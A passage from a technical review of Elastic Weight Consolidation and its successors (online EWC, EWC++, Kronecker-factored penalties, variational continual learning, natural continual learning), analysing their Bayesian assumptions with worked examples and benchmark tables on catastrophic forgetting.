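The parameter counts for the two EWC versions appear to include only one extra number per weight for each penalty, although each penalty needs two, an anchor and a Fisher value. Even by this lower count, EWC with separate penalties needed more storage than 50 separate networks, which were far more accurate.

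Online EWC scored 2.7 points higher than the original after one pass and 3.2 points higher after five. These gaps are modest next to the standard deviations across task orders, which ranged from 1.9 to 4.7 points for the two methods. The gaps also don't show whether the new anchor or the discount helped. Schwarz and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.99 and settled on 0.95, but they did not try $\gamma=1$, which would have isolated the effect of the anchor. When they tracked accuracy on the first alphabet as the model learned the other 49, they found no significant difference between the two versions.

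In an appendix, Schwarz and colleagues test the argument from the PNAS reply that separate penalties might do better when training stops early. They trained a very small network on five permuted MNIST tasks. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, EWC with separate penalties was more accurate than online EWC. With 10,000 steps, EWC with separate penalties retained the most recent tasks less well than with 500, as we would expect if the penalties for earlier tasks were keeping the weights close to their old values. Online EWC also retained the older tasks poorly at 10,000 steps, but still did better than ordinary training. The settings were deliberately left untuned, so these results give the reply's argument only limited support.

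On Atari games, neither version learned new tasks well. After learning one other game, an agent using EWC scored 55% of what a dedicated network scored on a new game, and an agent using online EWC scored 53%. After five other games, the figures were 54% and 57%. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the accumulation of Fisher penalties. But the scores were just as low after one game, when there was only one penalty, so the strength or form of a single penalty seems a likelier cause.

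Progress & Compress avoids this problem by using two networks. One learns the new task without a penalty. The other then learns to reproduce the first network's outputs, while online EWC preserves what it learned on earlier tasks. When the first network was reset before each game, its scores on new Atari games were 125% to 129% of a dedicated network's.

### What the discount means

If the losses are quadratic and $\lambda$ has the value that Bayes' rule gives, online EWC has an exact interpretation. Multiplying out the recursion for one weight, with task optima $a_t$ and curvatures $F_t$, gives

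$$\theta^*_T=\frac{\sum_{t\le T}\gamma^{\,T-t}F_t\,a_t}{\sum_{t\le T}\gamma^{\,T-t}F_t}.$$

A task $k$ steps back counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as the newest. With $\gamma=0.9$, the previous task has a weight of 0.9, the one ten steps back 0.35 and the one 50 steps back 0.005. These weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, so the network has an effective memory of about ten tasks.

A large $\lambda$ lengthens this memory, so $\gamma$ alone doesn't determine how long it is. If all tasks have equal curvature, $\gamma=0.9$, and $\lambda=10$ instead of 1, the penalty eventually becomes 90 times as stiff as the new task's loss. Each task then moves the weight only 1/91 of the way to its own optimum, and the anchor averages over roughly 90 tasks.

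In Bayesian terms, the discount widens the prior before each update, replacing a Gaussian of precision $P$ with one of precision $\gamma P$ and the same mean. With $\gamma=0.9$, every variance grows by 11%. This widening would be correct if the right weights drifted between tasks, because adding a random step of variance $(1/\gamma-1)/P$ to a weight produces the same wider Gaussian.

The drift it implies is rather artificial, since the steps are smaller for weights that earlier data determined precisely. Drift of the same size for every weight would reduce the precision of those weights most. For example, a step with variance 0.01 cuts a precision of 100 to 50, but a precision of 1 only to 0.99.

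Schwarz and colleagues arrived at $\gamma$ by considering tasks that return. When the network trains on an alphabet again, that alphabet's old contribution should be removed from the running sum before the new one is added. Huszár's corrected penalties allow this but need one penalty per task. Online EWC instead removes a share of the whole sum, without identifying the returning task. If 50 tasks contribute equally, the average contribution is 1/50 of the total, which suggests $\gamma=0.98$. The running sum then levels off at 50 tasks' worth of precision, however many times the network goes through the alphabets. On the first pass, though, a new task has no old contribution to remove, so the discount discards evidence about earlier tasks without replacing it.

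Down-weighting earlier tasks makes the result depend on task order, even when every task's loss is quadratic. In the four-task example with optima at 0, 6, 12 and 18, online EWC with $\gamma=0.9$ ends at 9.79, or at 8.21 if the order is reversed. The joint optimum is 9 in either order.

A weight can also lose its protection while no task is using it. Suppose a weight matters to task A, to none of the next 19 tasks, and then to the 20th, with the same curvature as for A. The weight stays at A's optimum until the 20th task, but the penalty holding it there weakens to $0.9^{20}=0.12$ of its original strength. The 20th task then moves the weight 89% of the way to its own optimum, instead of the 50% that $\gamma=1$ would allow. Schwarz and colleagues call this graceful forgetting, because old tasks fade at a controlled rate and only where newer ones compete with them. They suggest that it also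 helps when training on an old task never converged, since the approximation for that task was poor.

*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* derives online EWC as a limiting case of a more general Bayesian method. It interprets $\gamma$ as giving the prior and the posterior different temperatures. Changing a distribution's temperature means raising it to a power, which for a Gaussian multiplies the precision by that power. The paper reports that different temperatures did not improve performance, but its benchmarks included sequences of six, eight and ten tasks, which are too short to gain much from forgetting.

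### Growing stiffness

The case for discounting is stronger in long sequences. With $\gamma=1$, the precision can only grow. If every task has the same curvature along a weight, the penalty is $t-1$ times as stiff as the new task's loss when task $t$ begins. Training on task $t$ then moves the weight a fraction

$$\frac{1}{(t-1)+1}=\frac1t$$

of the way from the anchor to the task's own optimum. With $\gamma<1$, the fraction levels off at $1-\gamma$.

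| Task | Movement with γ = 1 | Movement with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 50% | 53% |
| 10th | 10% | 15% |
| 50th | 2% | 10% |
| 100th | 1% | 10% |

The $1/t$ decline is consistent with Bayes' rule, as in the random-pattern experiment, but it is harmful when a new task needs a different value. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call the inability to learn new tasks intransigence. To measure it, they train a second network on all the data so far and subtract the sequential network's accuracy on the newest task from the second network's. If the sequential network reaches 80% and the second network 95%, the intransigence is 0.15.

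Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, analyse the decline in a network with many weights. They start from Kirkpatrick and colleagues' random-pattern model and add a hidden layer of $M$ units with fixed random input weights. Only the output weights learn. On average, each pattern adds $1/M$ to the Fisher value of every output weight, so after $t$ patterns the stiffness is $t/M$. Minimising the squared error on the next pattern plus this penalty removes a fraction

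$$\frac{1}{1+t/M}=\frac{M}{M+t}$$

of the network's error on that pattern.

Raghunathan and colleagues describe this as a power-law decline, proportional to $1/t$, in the new information that a fixed-size network can take in. That is accurate once $t$ is much larger than $M$, but by the same formula a wide network can learn many patterns before the decline matters. With 1,000 hidden units, the fraction is 99% after 10 patterns, 50% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000. In the single-weight example, $M=1$, so the decline begins immediately.

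Their remedy, also called NORACL, adds units to a layer when two conditions hold: the existing units already produce largely independent patterns of activity, and the current task's Fisher values are high compared with those of past tasks. The new weights have Fisher values of zero, so the penalty does not restrain them. In the random-pattern model, the new output weights absorb the whole new pattern and the old output weights do not change. The network's outputs for old patterns can still change, because the new units also respond to old inputs. In experiments on permuted MNIST, however, removing the units grown during a task hardly affected accuracy on earlier tasks.

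In a test with 50 permutations, Raghunathan and colleagues compared a growing network with two fixed ones. The growing network started with two hidden layers of 32 units, the same size as one of the fixed networks. The other fixed network had layers of 75 and 32 units, about the size the growing network eventually reached. The growing network overtook this larger fixed one within ten tasks and finished with the highest average accuracy, though that was only about 48%. The researchers concede that a much larger fixed network would probably have done better.

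The theory does not fully explain these results. It assumes a sum of Fisher values, but the experiments use a running average, $\bar F\leftarrow0.9\,\bar F+0.1\,F_T$, which levels off instead of growing if every task has the same Fisher values. This average is a discounted sum multiplied by 0.1, so the fixed networks already had a form of discounting and still lost much of their ability to learn. The penalty strengths of 500 to 5,000 in the MNIST experiments may be part of the reason, since a weight can be too stiff to learn even if its stiffness has stopped growing.

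Extra capacity does not always help, either. In another experiment, networks with EWC learned five tasks, each a pair of image classes, using features from a pretrained network. Increasing the number of trainable parameters from 82,000 to 1.5 million left accuracy at about 85%. Five tasks are probably too few to use up the capacity of even the smallest network.

### Updating without task boundaries

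Online EWC requires knowledge of when one task ends and the next begins, but not of which task is being learned. Schwarz and colleagues argue that detecting a boundary is easier than identifying a task, because a change in simple statistics of the data or rewards often reveals it. Other versions do some or all of the updating during training.

Chaudhry and colleagues developed EWC++ at about the same time as online EWC. It calculates Fisher values from each training batch and keeps a moving average,

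$$\bar F\leftarrow\alpha F_{\text{batch}}+(1-\alpha)\bar F ,$$

which makes a separate pass over the data unnecessary. At the end of each task, EWC++ saves the average and the current weights to define the next penalty, so it still depends on boundaries.

EWC++ breaks the assumption that the curvature comes from the mode, because its average includes squared gradients from all the weight settings that training passed through. Chaudhry and colleagues see some benefit in this because Fisher values at the end of training can be close to zero and give almost no protection. They also justify the penalty without a posterior, by showing that for small changes in the weights, $\frac12\sum_iF_i\Delta_i^2$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's predicted probabilities have moved. To capture more of the training path, they add a second importance score similar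 to the one in Synaptic Intelligence.

The moving average also discounts old values at every training step instead of once per task. After $n$ steps, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the old average remains. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 5,000 steps per task, this is 0.7%, so the penalty protects almost nothing except the latest task. Keeping 90% of the old average would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.00002. Training twice as long on a task squares the fraction that remains, even if the extra steps only repeat the same data.

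Another option is to update the anchor and the Fisher values on a fixed schedule. This breaks the assumption that training has reached a mode before each update, and it can count the same data several times. In the four-task example with $\gamma=1$, training on B ends at 3, the joint optimum of A and B. If we update the penalty and continue training on the same data, the weight moves to 4. Repeating this moves it to 4.5. Each update counts B once more, so the schedule determines B's influence. This repeated counting does not occur if each interval brings new data.

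Theologitis, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage*, tested a fixed schedule on image classification. Three simulated institutions trained a shared model to recognise the genre of paintings, such as landscape or portrait, without exchanging their pictures. The model trained on four artistic styles, with five rounds for each. The running sum of importance values had a discount of 0.95.

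Updating the sum every two rounds gave a final accuracy of 66.9%, and accuracy on earlier styles fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Updating every five rounds gave 65.9% and a fall of 7.5 points, while training without a penalty gave 63.2% and a fall of 11.3 points. The five-round updates coincided with the changes of style, so only the two-round schedule tested updates in the middle of a task. The one-point difference in final accuracy between the two schedules is too small to show that such updates help, especially without error bars.

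In reinforcement learning, there may be no task boundaries to detect. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated robots whose body mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy wave. Agents with online EWC learned better than agents that reset some of their weights to regain flexibility, which suggests that forgetting hindered learning more than lost flexibility did in these environments.

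Such gradual change breaks the assumption that one set of weights is right for all the data. Setting $\gamma<1$ implies that the weights drift, which is a closer match, but random drift does not account for conditions that return, as the robots' masses did. A method that links each weight to a chain of slower-changing copies did better than online EWC. Chua and colleagues found that chains with six or nine variables worked better than chains with three, which suggests that remembering over several timescales helps when old conditions recur. Online EWC has only one $\gamma$, so it discounts all old evidence at the same rate.

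## 2018–2021: better Gaussian approximations

If the Bayesian account explains why EWC works, a more accurate approximation of the posterior should lead to less forgetting. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups replaced EWC's Gaussian with others that should fit better and measured the accuracy of the resulting networks. Some kept the interactions between weights that EWC drops. Others changed the rule for fitting the Gaussian, or the steps that training takes towards the new optimum.

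### What the diagonal approximation loses

Suppose two weights have the Hessian

$$H=10\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The quadratic penalty is then $\frac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=5(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2$, which depends only on the sum of the two changes. It is 0 for a move of $(1,-1)$ and 20 for a move of $(1,1)$. The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries of $H$, so the penalty becomes $5(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2)$, which is 10 for both moves.

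Both errors do harm. Suppose the weights start at $(0,0)$ and task B's loss is half the squared distance to its own optimum. If that optimum is $(1,-1)$, the weights reach it under the full penalty without any damage to task A, but the diagonal penalty stops them at $(0.09,-0.09)$, an eleventh of the way. If B's optimum is $(1,1)$, the full penalty holds both weights at 0.048, while the diagonal penalty lets them reach 0.091, which raises A's loss from 0.045 to 0.165. Increasing $\lambda$ would reduce the damage in the second case, but it would hold the weights even closer to their starting point in the first.

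The diagonal approximation preserves the total stiffness but distributes it wrongly between directions. The true stiffness is 20 along $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$, while the approximation gives 10 along both. The error can be much larger with more weights. If $n$ weights all interact this strongly and move together by the same amount, the true penalty is $n$ times the penalty under the diagonal approximation.

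This error is probably common in real networks. The curvature between two weights that lead into the same unit depends on the product of the inputs they multiply. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in any layer that takes them as inputs, these products are positive on average and the effects of the weights tend to add up.

### Kronecker factors

Ritter, Botev and Barber kept the interactions within each layer in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. A layer multiplies its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get the sums $h=Wa$, which then pass through the units. For a single example, the chain rule gives

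$$\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}\,\partial W_{kl}}=a_j\,a_l\,G_{ik},\qquad G_{ik}=\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_k}.$$

For a single example, each entry of the layer's Hessian is the product of a number that depends only on the inputs and a number that depends only on the sums. The Hessian is therefore a Kronecker product, $aa^{\top}\otimes G$, in which each entry of $aa^{\top}$ multiplies a complete copy of $G$. For a whole dataset, the correct Hessian is the average of these products over the examples. Ritter and colleagues instead use the Kronecker product of the two averages, so they only need to store two small matrices, $\bar A$ and $\bar G$.

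A layer with 784 inputs and 100 units has 78,400 weights. Its full Hessian has about 6.1 billion entries, while $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ together have about 625,000, or eight per weight. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units, the two factors have only two entries per weight. The program can compute the penalty without building the full Hessian. For a change $\Delta W$ in the layer's weights, the penalty is $\frac12\sum_{ij}\Delta W_{ij}\,(\bar G\,\Delta W\,\bar A)_{ij}$ multiplied by the number of examples. As in EWC, the method uses the Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

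The method still ignores interactions between layers. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the two weights belong to different layers, so the Kronecker version drops the same off-diagonal entries as EWC does.

*Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) attributes the Kronecker version's greater accuracy to the off-diagonal entries. But the Kronecker version can be less accurate on the diagonal. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one unit, and there are two examples. One example has inputs $(1,0)$ and a curvature of 0.25 at the unit. The other has inputs $(0,1)$ and a curvature of 0.01, because the network is confident about it. EWC would use the correct diagonal, $(0.125,0.005)$. The Kronecker version multiplies the average squared inputs by the average curvature, which gives $(0.065,0.065)$ and makes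 the two weights equally important. It is therefore more accurate overall only if the benefit of including the off-diagonal entries outweighs the errors this averaging introduces on the diagonal.

### Results on 50 tasks

Ritter and colleagues combined the Kronecker factors with Huszár's single penalty and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on 50 permuted MNIST tasks. Its average accuracy stayed above 90%, close to that of a network trained on all the data at once. The diagonal versions did substantially worse.

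The clearest evidence for the Bayesian account comes from the runs with $\lambda=1$, the value that Bayes' rule gives. Both the diagonal and Kronecker versions gradually forgot the first task, but the Kronecker version forgot it more slowly and was more accurate on the newest task. The Kronecker version worked best with $\lambda=3$. With $\lambda=100$, it remembered the first task perfectly but could no longer learn new ones well. No value of $\lambda$ gave the diagonal version as good a balance between old and new tasks.

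Ritter and colleagues also compared the single penalty with one penalty per task, a comparison missing from the exchange in PNAS. The single penalty was more accurate on the 50 permutations, particularly with the diagonal approximation. It had no such advantage on a sequence of five image datasets, where the diagonal version averaged 82.7% with a single penalty and 83.0% with separate ones. In both experiments, the curvature approximation made a bigger difference than the number of penalties. Recalculating every old task's curvature at the newest weights, which requires the old data, did not help significantly.

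With a single penalty, Kronecker factors raised average accuracy on the five image datasets from 82.7% to 85.4%. About two thirds of this gain came from the last two datasets, photographs of house numbers and of ten kinds of object. The better approximation therefore helped the network learn new tasks more than it helped it remember old ones. We would expect this if the diagonal penalty had been blocking harmless combinations of weight changes.

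### Rotating the weights

Another way to deal with the off-diagonal entries is to change the coordinates. In *Rotate your Networks*, Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018) reparameterise the network so that its Fisher matrix becomes approximately diagonal, then apply ordinary EWC. In the two-weight example, the new coordinates would be $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(\theta_1-\theta_2)/\sqrt2$. The Hessian in these coordinates is diagonal, with entries 20 and 0, so the diagonal penalty is exact.

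Finding the best rotation for a whole layer would require its full Fisher matrix. Vitalab's *rotate your network* (2018) explains how the method avoids this with two smaller rotations, $U_1$ computed from the layer's inputs and $U_2$ from its gradients. The network then learns $W'=U_2^{\top}WU_1^{\top}$ instead of $W$. The layer applies $U_1$ before $W'$ and $U_2$ after it, and keeps both fixed. Its output is unchanged because $U_2W'U_1=W$.

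The rotation method uses the same two sources of information as the Kronecker method, but EWC can still calculate a separate Fisher value for each rotated weight. According to Vitalab's summary, the method did better than standard EWC on several datasets. Its weakness is that one rotation generally cannot make the Fisher matrices of two tasks diagonal at once.

### The memory cost of an accurate penalty

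*Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (2021) proves that EWC can fail when its penalty approximates the old loss poorly, and that a better approximation fixes the problem. The better approximation uses a sketch of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. When the squared error is near zero, the Hessian is $J^{\top}J$, as in French and Chater's method. The sketch is a smaller matrix that approximately preserves this product.

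Achieving the theoretical guarantee may take a lot of memory. For the network of 478,000 weights in the original MNIST experiment, a sketch with 1,000 rows would contain 478 million numbers, ten times the number of pixels in MNIST's 60,000 training images. Keeping the old data would take less memory. The result supports the idea that EWC depends on the quality of its approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that an adequate approximation will be small enough to be useful.

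### Variational continual learning

The Laplace approximation measures curvature at a single point. Variational inference instead looks for the Gaussian that is closest to the posterior as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to sequences of tasks in 2018 and called the method variational continual learning (VCL). After task $T$, with $S$ the task before it, VCL chooses the Gaussian $q_T$ that minimises

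$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_T}\big[\mathcal L_T(\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_T\,\|\,q_S\big).$$

The first term is the new task's loss, averaged over weights drawn from the Gaussian. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous Gaussian, which penalises changes to the means and variances. *Facilitating Bayesian Continual Learning by Natural Gradients and Stein Gradients* points out that a Bayesian learner can also retain old knowledge in a coreset, a small sample of the old data. Results for VCL with a coreset therefore depend on both the coreset and the posterior approximation.

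For the coin with 8 heads in 10 throws, variational inference gives a Gaussian with a mean of roughly 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The exact values are 1.59 and 0.88, while the Laplace approximation gives 1.39 and 0.79. The improvement is much smaller for the batch with 99 heads in 100 throws. Moving to log-odds of zero raises the true loss by 63.7, but the variational Gaussian predicts an increase of about 12.6 and the Laplace approximation predicts 10.5. Both are far too low because the loss is too lopsided for a Gaussian to fit well.

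VCL normally uses one variance per weight, so, like EWC, it doesn't capture interactions between weights. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, by Loo, Swaroop and Turner, compares VCL with online EWC on five benchmarks. Two of these use handwritten mathematical symbols, with only 16 training images per class.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Online EWC | VCL | Generalised VCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
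| Symbols, similar tasks | 75.3% | 73.4% | 78.4% | 88.9% |
| Symbols, distinct tasks | 47.1% | 56.4% | 45.8% | 64.4% |
| Digits and Japanese characters | 76.2% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Small photographs (Split-CIFAR) | 74.7% | 77.1% | 44.2% | 70.6% |
| Eight image datasets | 35.4% | 62.8% | 26.9% | 49.0% |

VCL did better than online EWC only on the similar symbols, and on three of the benchmarks it did worse than training with no protection. This is partly because it switches off units and cannot switch them on again. If a unit is of little use for the first task, the divergence term pulls its incoming weights back to the wide initial prior. Weights drawn from this prior add noise, so training makes the unit's bias strongly negative to switch it off. The bias has a small variance, so the divergence term then keeps it negative during all later tasks.

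Loo and colleagues addressed this with FiLM layers, which scale and shift each unit's output by task-specific numbers. A task can then turn off a unit without locking the bias it shares with other tasks. With FiLM layers, generalised VCL reached 80.0% accuracy on both Split-CIFAR and the eight datasets. On average, FiLM layers raised accuracy by over 10% for the variational methods but by only 2.2% for online EWC, so they mostly corrected a problem with variational training.

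### From VCL to online EWC

Generalised VCL multiplies the divergence term by a number $\beta$. If $P_T$ is the precision matrix of $q_T$ and $H_T$ is the Hessian of the new task's loss, the best Gaussian satisfies

$$P_T=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_T}\big[H_T(\theta)\big]+P_S .$$

With $\beta=1$, this is VCL, and the curvature is an average over the Gaussian. A smaller $\beta$ makes the Gaussian narrower, so the average covers a smaller region. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the Gaussian shrinks to a point, and the formula uses the Hessian at that point, as the Laplace approximation does.

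The precision itself grows in proportion to $1/\beta$, but the $\beta$ in front of the divergence cancels this. What remains for the means is

$$\mathcal L_T(\theta)+\frac12(\theta-\theta^*_S)^{\top}\Big(\sum_{t<T}H_t\Big)(\theta-\theta^*_S).$$

This is the single penalty without a discount. For tasks of equal size, it becomes online EWC with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$ if the precision matrix is diagonal and the Fisher information replaces the Hessian. Using Kronecker factors instead of a diagonal matrix gives the method of Ritter and colleagues.

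Generalised VCL without FiLM layers scored lower than online EWC on Split-CIFAR and on the eight datasets, even though a search over $\beta$ should in principle never do worse. Loo and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. On a toy problem with three parameters, the solutions approached those of online EWC as $\beta$ shrank, but the smallest value needed 100,000 small steps and took ten times as long as $\beta=1$. On real networks, they chose values between 0.05 and 0.2. The scores therefore depend both on how good the best Gaussian fit would be and on how close training gets to it.

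### λ as a temperature

Neither VCL nor this limit contains the free penalty strength that EWC relies on. Loo and colleagues add it by raising the old Gaussian to the power $\lambda$, which lowers its temperature and has the same effect as counting every old example $\lambda$ times.

The values of $\lambda$ that work best imply very cold posteriors. Loo and colleagues report that online EWC usually needs a $\lambda$ between 10 and 1,000, and their own searches chose values from 5 to 10,000. If task A has 60,000 examples, $\lambda=100$ treats them as 6 million, which shrinks all the standard deviations by a factor of 10. For the coin with 8 heads in 10 throws, the Gaussian's 95% interval for the probability of heads would narrow from 0.46–0.95 to 0.77–0.82. Ten throws don't justify so narrow an interval, so a penalty with $\lambda=100$ no longer represents what can be inferred about the weights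 from the old data.

The method has to apply $\lambda$ without compounding it across tasks. If each new Gaussian included the previous one at $\lambda$ times its precision, a task three steps back would be weighted by $\lambda^3$, or 1,000 for $\lambda=10$. Loo and colleagues prevent this by raising both Gaussians in the divergence to the same power. Ritter and colleagues multiply each task's Hessian by $\lambda$ once, when they add it to the sum.

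Loo and colleagues draw a parallel with "cold posteriors", which other researchers had found to improve the accuracy of Bayesian neural networks. The parallel is incomplete because cooling an entire posterior narrows it without moving its mode, and EWC uses only the mode. EWC's $\lambda$ moves the mode because it cools the evidence from old tasks but not from the new one. A task's data therefore count once while the network is learning it and $\lambda$ times afterwards, a change that Bayes' rule does not justify.

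Ritter and colleagues suggest using the best $\lambda$ as a diagnostic. If it is far from 1, the Gaussian must be a poor estimate of the uncertainty about the weights. The best value for their Kronecker version was 3, which suggests that even this Gaussian was somewhat too wide. They also trained a ten-way classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. The Kronecker version did slightly better than the diagonal one and needed a weaker penalty, though both needed a stronger penalty than on permuted MNIST.

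A large $\lambda$ can compensate for a diagonal approximation that penalizes joint weight changes too little, or for Fisher values that are too small because the network's predictions are confident. The right amount depends on the network and the tasks, so we have to tune $\lambda$ rather than calculate it in advance.

### Natural continual learning

A large $\lambda$ may also compensate for a problem with gradient descent itself. Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Natural continual learning* that gradient descent can make a network forget old tasks even when the penalty is exact. In one of their toy examples, the path to the joint optimum passes through weights that perform badly on the old task. In another, the combined loss has two minima, and gradient descent ends in the one where the network has forgotten the old task.

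Their method, natural continual learning (NCL), uses the old precision matrix $\Lambda$ to choose the steps as well as the objective. At each step, it looks for the largest reduction in the objective among changes $\delta$ with $\frac12\delta^{\top}\Lambda\delta\le r^2$, where $r$ is a small number. This limits the approximate damage that one step can do to the old tasks. With a learning rate $\eta$, the solution is

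$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\eta\left[\Lambda^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L_B(\theta)+(\theta-\theta^*_A)\right].$$

Ordinary gradient descent on the same objective would use $\nabla\mathcal L_B+\Lambda(\theta-\theta^*_A)$ in the brackets. NCL multiplies this gradient by $\Lambda^{-1}$, which changes the parameters' path but not the points where the steps become zero.

In the earlier two-parameter example, task A has curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and B's gradient at A's optimum is $(1,-2)$. Gradient descent starts by moving the second weight twice as far as the first. NCL divides the gradient by the curvatures, so its first step moves the second weight 200 times as far as the first. Both methods can end at the same point, $(0.909,1.818)$. NCL also avoids the instability that Maltoni and Lomonaco found with large Fisher values, because its penalty shrinks every weight's distance from the anchor by the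 same fraction.

However, NCL relies heavily on small precisions. It takes its largest steps along directions with almost no Fisher information, and the perturbation test on Atari had already shown that moving the weights along such directions can still hurt performance. A precision of exactly zero would make the step infinite, so the method needs the initial prior or a small added constant. NCL also has to invert $\Lambda$, which is difficult because a sum of Kronecker products is not itself a Kronecker product. Kao and colleagues replace the sum after each task with the single Kronecker product that gives the closest Gaussian.

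They compared the methods in three settings. In task-incremental learning, the network is told at test time which task it is facing. In domain-incremental learning, it is not told, but every task uses the same set of outputs. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among the classes from all the tasks. In the table, "Kronecker" is the penalty of Ritter and colleagues, and "joint" is training on all the data together.

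| Benchmark and setting | No protection | EWC | Kronecker | NCL | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task | 81.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Split MNIST, domain | 59.5% | 63.4% | 67.9% | 91.5% | 98.7% |
| Split MNIST, class | 19.9% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 69.3% | 98.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100, task | 61.4% | 75.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain | 18.4% | 20.0% | 26.6% | 38.8% | 46.9% |
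| Split CIFAR-100, class | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

Replacing the diagonal with Kronecker factors gained at most 6.6 points, while moving from the Kronecker penalty to NCL, which uses the same kind of curvature, gained up to 49. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the steps, because Kao and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for the Kronecker penalty and the width of the initial prior for NCL. With a standard prior and no tuning, NCL's score fell from 91.5% to 84.9% on domain-incremental split MNIST and from 69.3% to 47.5% on the class-incremental version.

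A cleaner comparison used recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs, on six tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. With $\lambda=1$, NCL and the Kronecker penalty had the same objective and approximated the precision in the same way, but NCL learned all six tasks while the Kronecker penalty failed catastrophically. With $\lambda$ between 100 and 1,000, the Kronecker penalty performed about as well as methods that restrict the direction of each step.

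Kao and colleagues trained the Kronecker penalty with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If $\lambda$ is large, the penalty dominates these gradients, so Adam takes smaller steps along weights that matter to old tasks, much as NCL does. To test this explanation, they used a large $\lambda$ to calculate Adam's divisor but kept $\lambda=1$ in the gradient. This was enough to overcome catastrophic forgetting. Using $\lambda=1$ for the divisor and a large $\lambda$ in the gradient also helped, but less.

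This result undermines $\lambda$ as a diagnostic, since a large best value can reflect the optimiser instead of a poor Gaussian approximation. The optimiser is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Ritter and colleagues did not use Adam when they split the ten digits into two halves, and they still needed a strong penalty.

### How far accuracy followed fidelity

Kronecker factors improved on the diagonal in most of these experiments, including the untuned runs with $\lambda=1$ on permuted MNIST. This is good evidence that interactions between weights matter. But the accuracy of the approximation explains only part of the results. VCL gives a better Gaussian than Laplace in the coin model but often did worse in networks. In class-incremental learning on split MNIST, orthogonal weight modification, which has no penalty and does not aim for a mode of the posterior, still did better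 than NCL, reaching 80.7%.

Tuning makes the comparisons harder to interpret. VCL had no penalty strength to adjust, whereas Loo and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for online EWC on the first three tasks of most benchmarks. Ritter and colleagues chose settings by validation error on all 50 permutations, which requires held-out data from every old task. Kao and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ for EWC ranged from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{13}$ across their experiments. The lowest value came from class-incremental CIFAR-100, where EWC did no better than ordinary training, so the values they searched performed nearly the same.

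None of these accuracy scores directly measures how close a Gaussian is to a network's true posterior. We also cannot determine from them whether the true posterior would have prevented forgetting. Testing that would require sampling from the posterior instead of approximating it.

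## 2018–2023: does Bayesian updating itself prevent forgetting?

A better approximation to the posterior only helps if the exact posterior would have protected the old tasks. EWC's derivation takes this for granted, since it starts by assuming that one set of weights can serve every task and that the tasks' data are independent given those weights. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tested this premise by changing what a network had to answer at test time, and later by replacing the Gaussian approximation with samples from the posterior.

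### Three settings for the same digits

Researchers can run split MNIST, with its five tasks of two digits each, in any of the three settings. Suppose the pairs are in numerical order and a network trained on all five tasks receives an image of a 2. In task-incremental learning, it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, it has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means telling even digits from odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all ten digits.

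The output layer usually differs between the settings. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own output units, called a head, and the tasks share the rest of the network. In the other two settings, all tasks share one head, which has two output units in domain-incremental learning and ten in class-incremental learning.

Van de Ven and Tolias compared EWC with other methods in all three settings in *Three scenarios for continual learning* and, with Tuytelaars, repeated the comparison in *Three types of incremental learning*. Both studies used networks with two hidden layers of 400 units and tuned $\lambda$ by grid search. In the table, generative replay means training a second network to produce images of old digits and mixing those images into later training. Stored replay mixes in real images instead, with 100 stored per digit.

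| Split MNIST | Task | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: no protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| 2019: EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| 2019: online EWC | 99.1% | 64.3% | 20.0% |
| 2019: generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| 2019: joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| 2022: no protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| 2022: EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| 2022: stored replay | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
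| 2022: joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

In class-incremental and domain-incremental learning, the two harder settings, EWC does little better than a network that retains only the last of five tasks. In class-incremental learning, such a network would get the last task right and the other four wrong, for an average accuracy of 20%. In domain-incremental learning, it would guess between two answers on the other four and average 60%.

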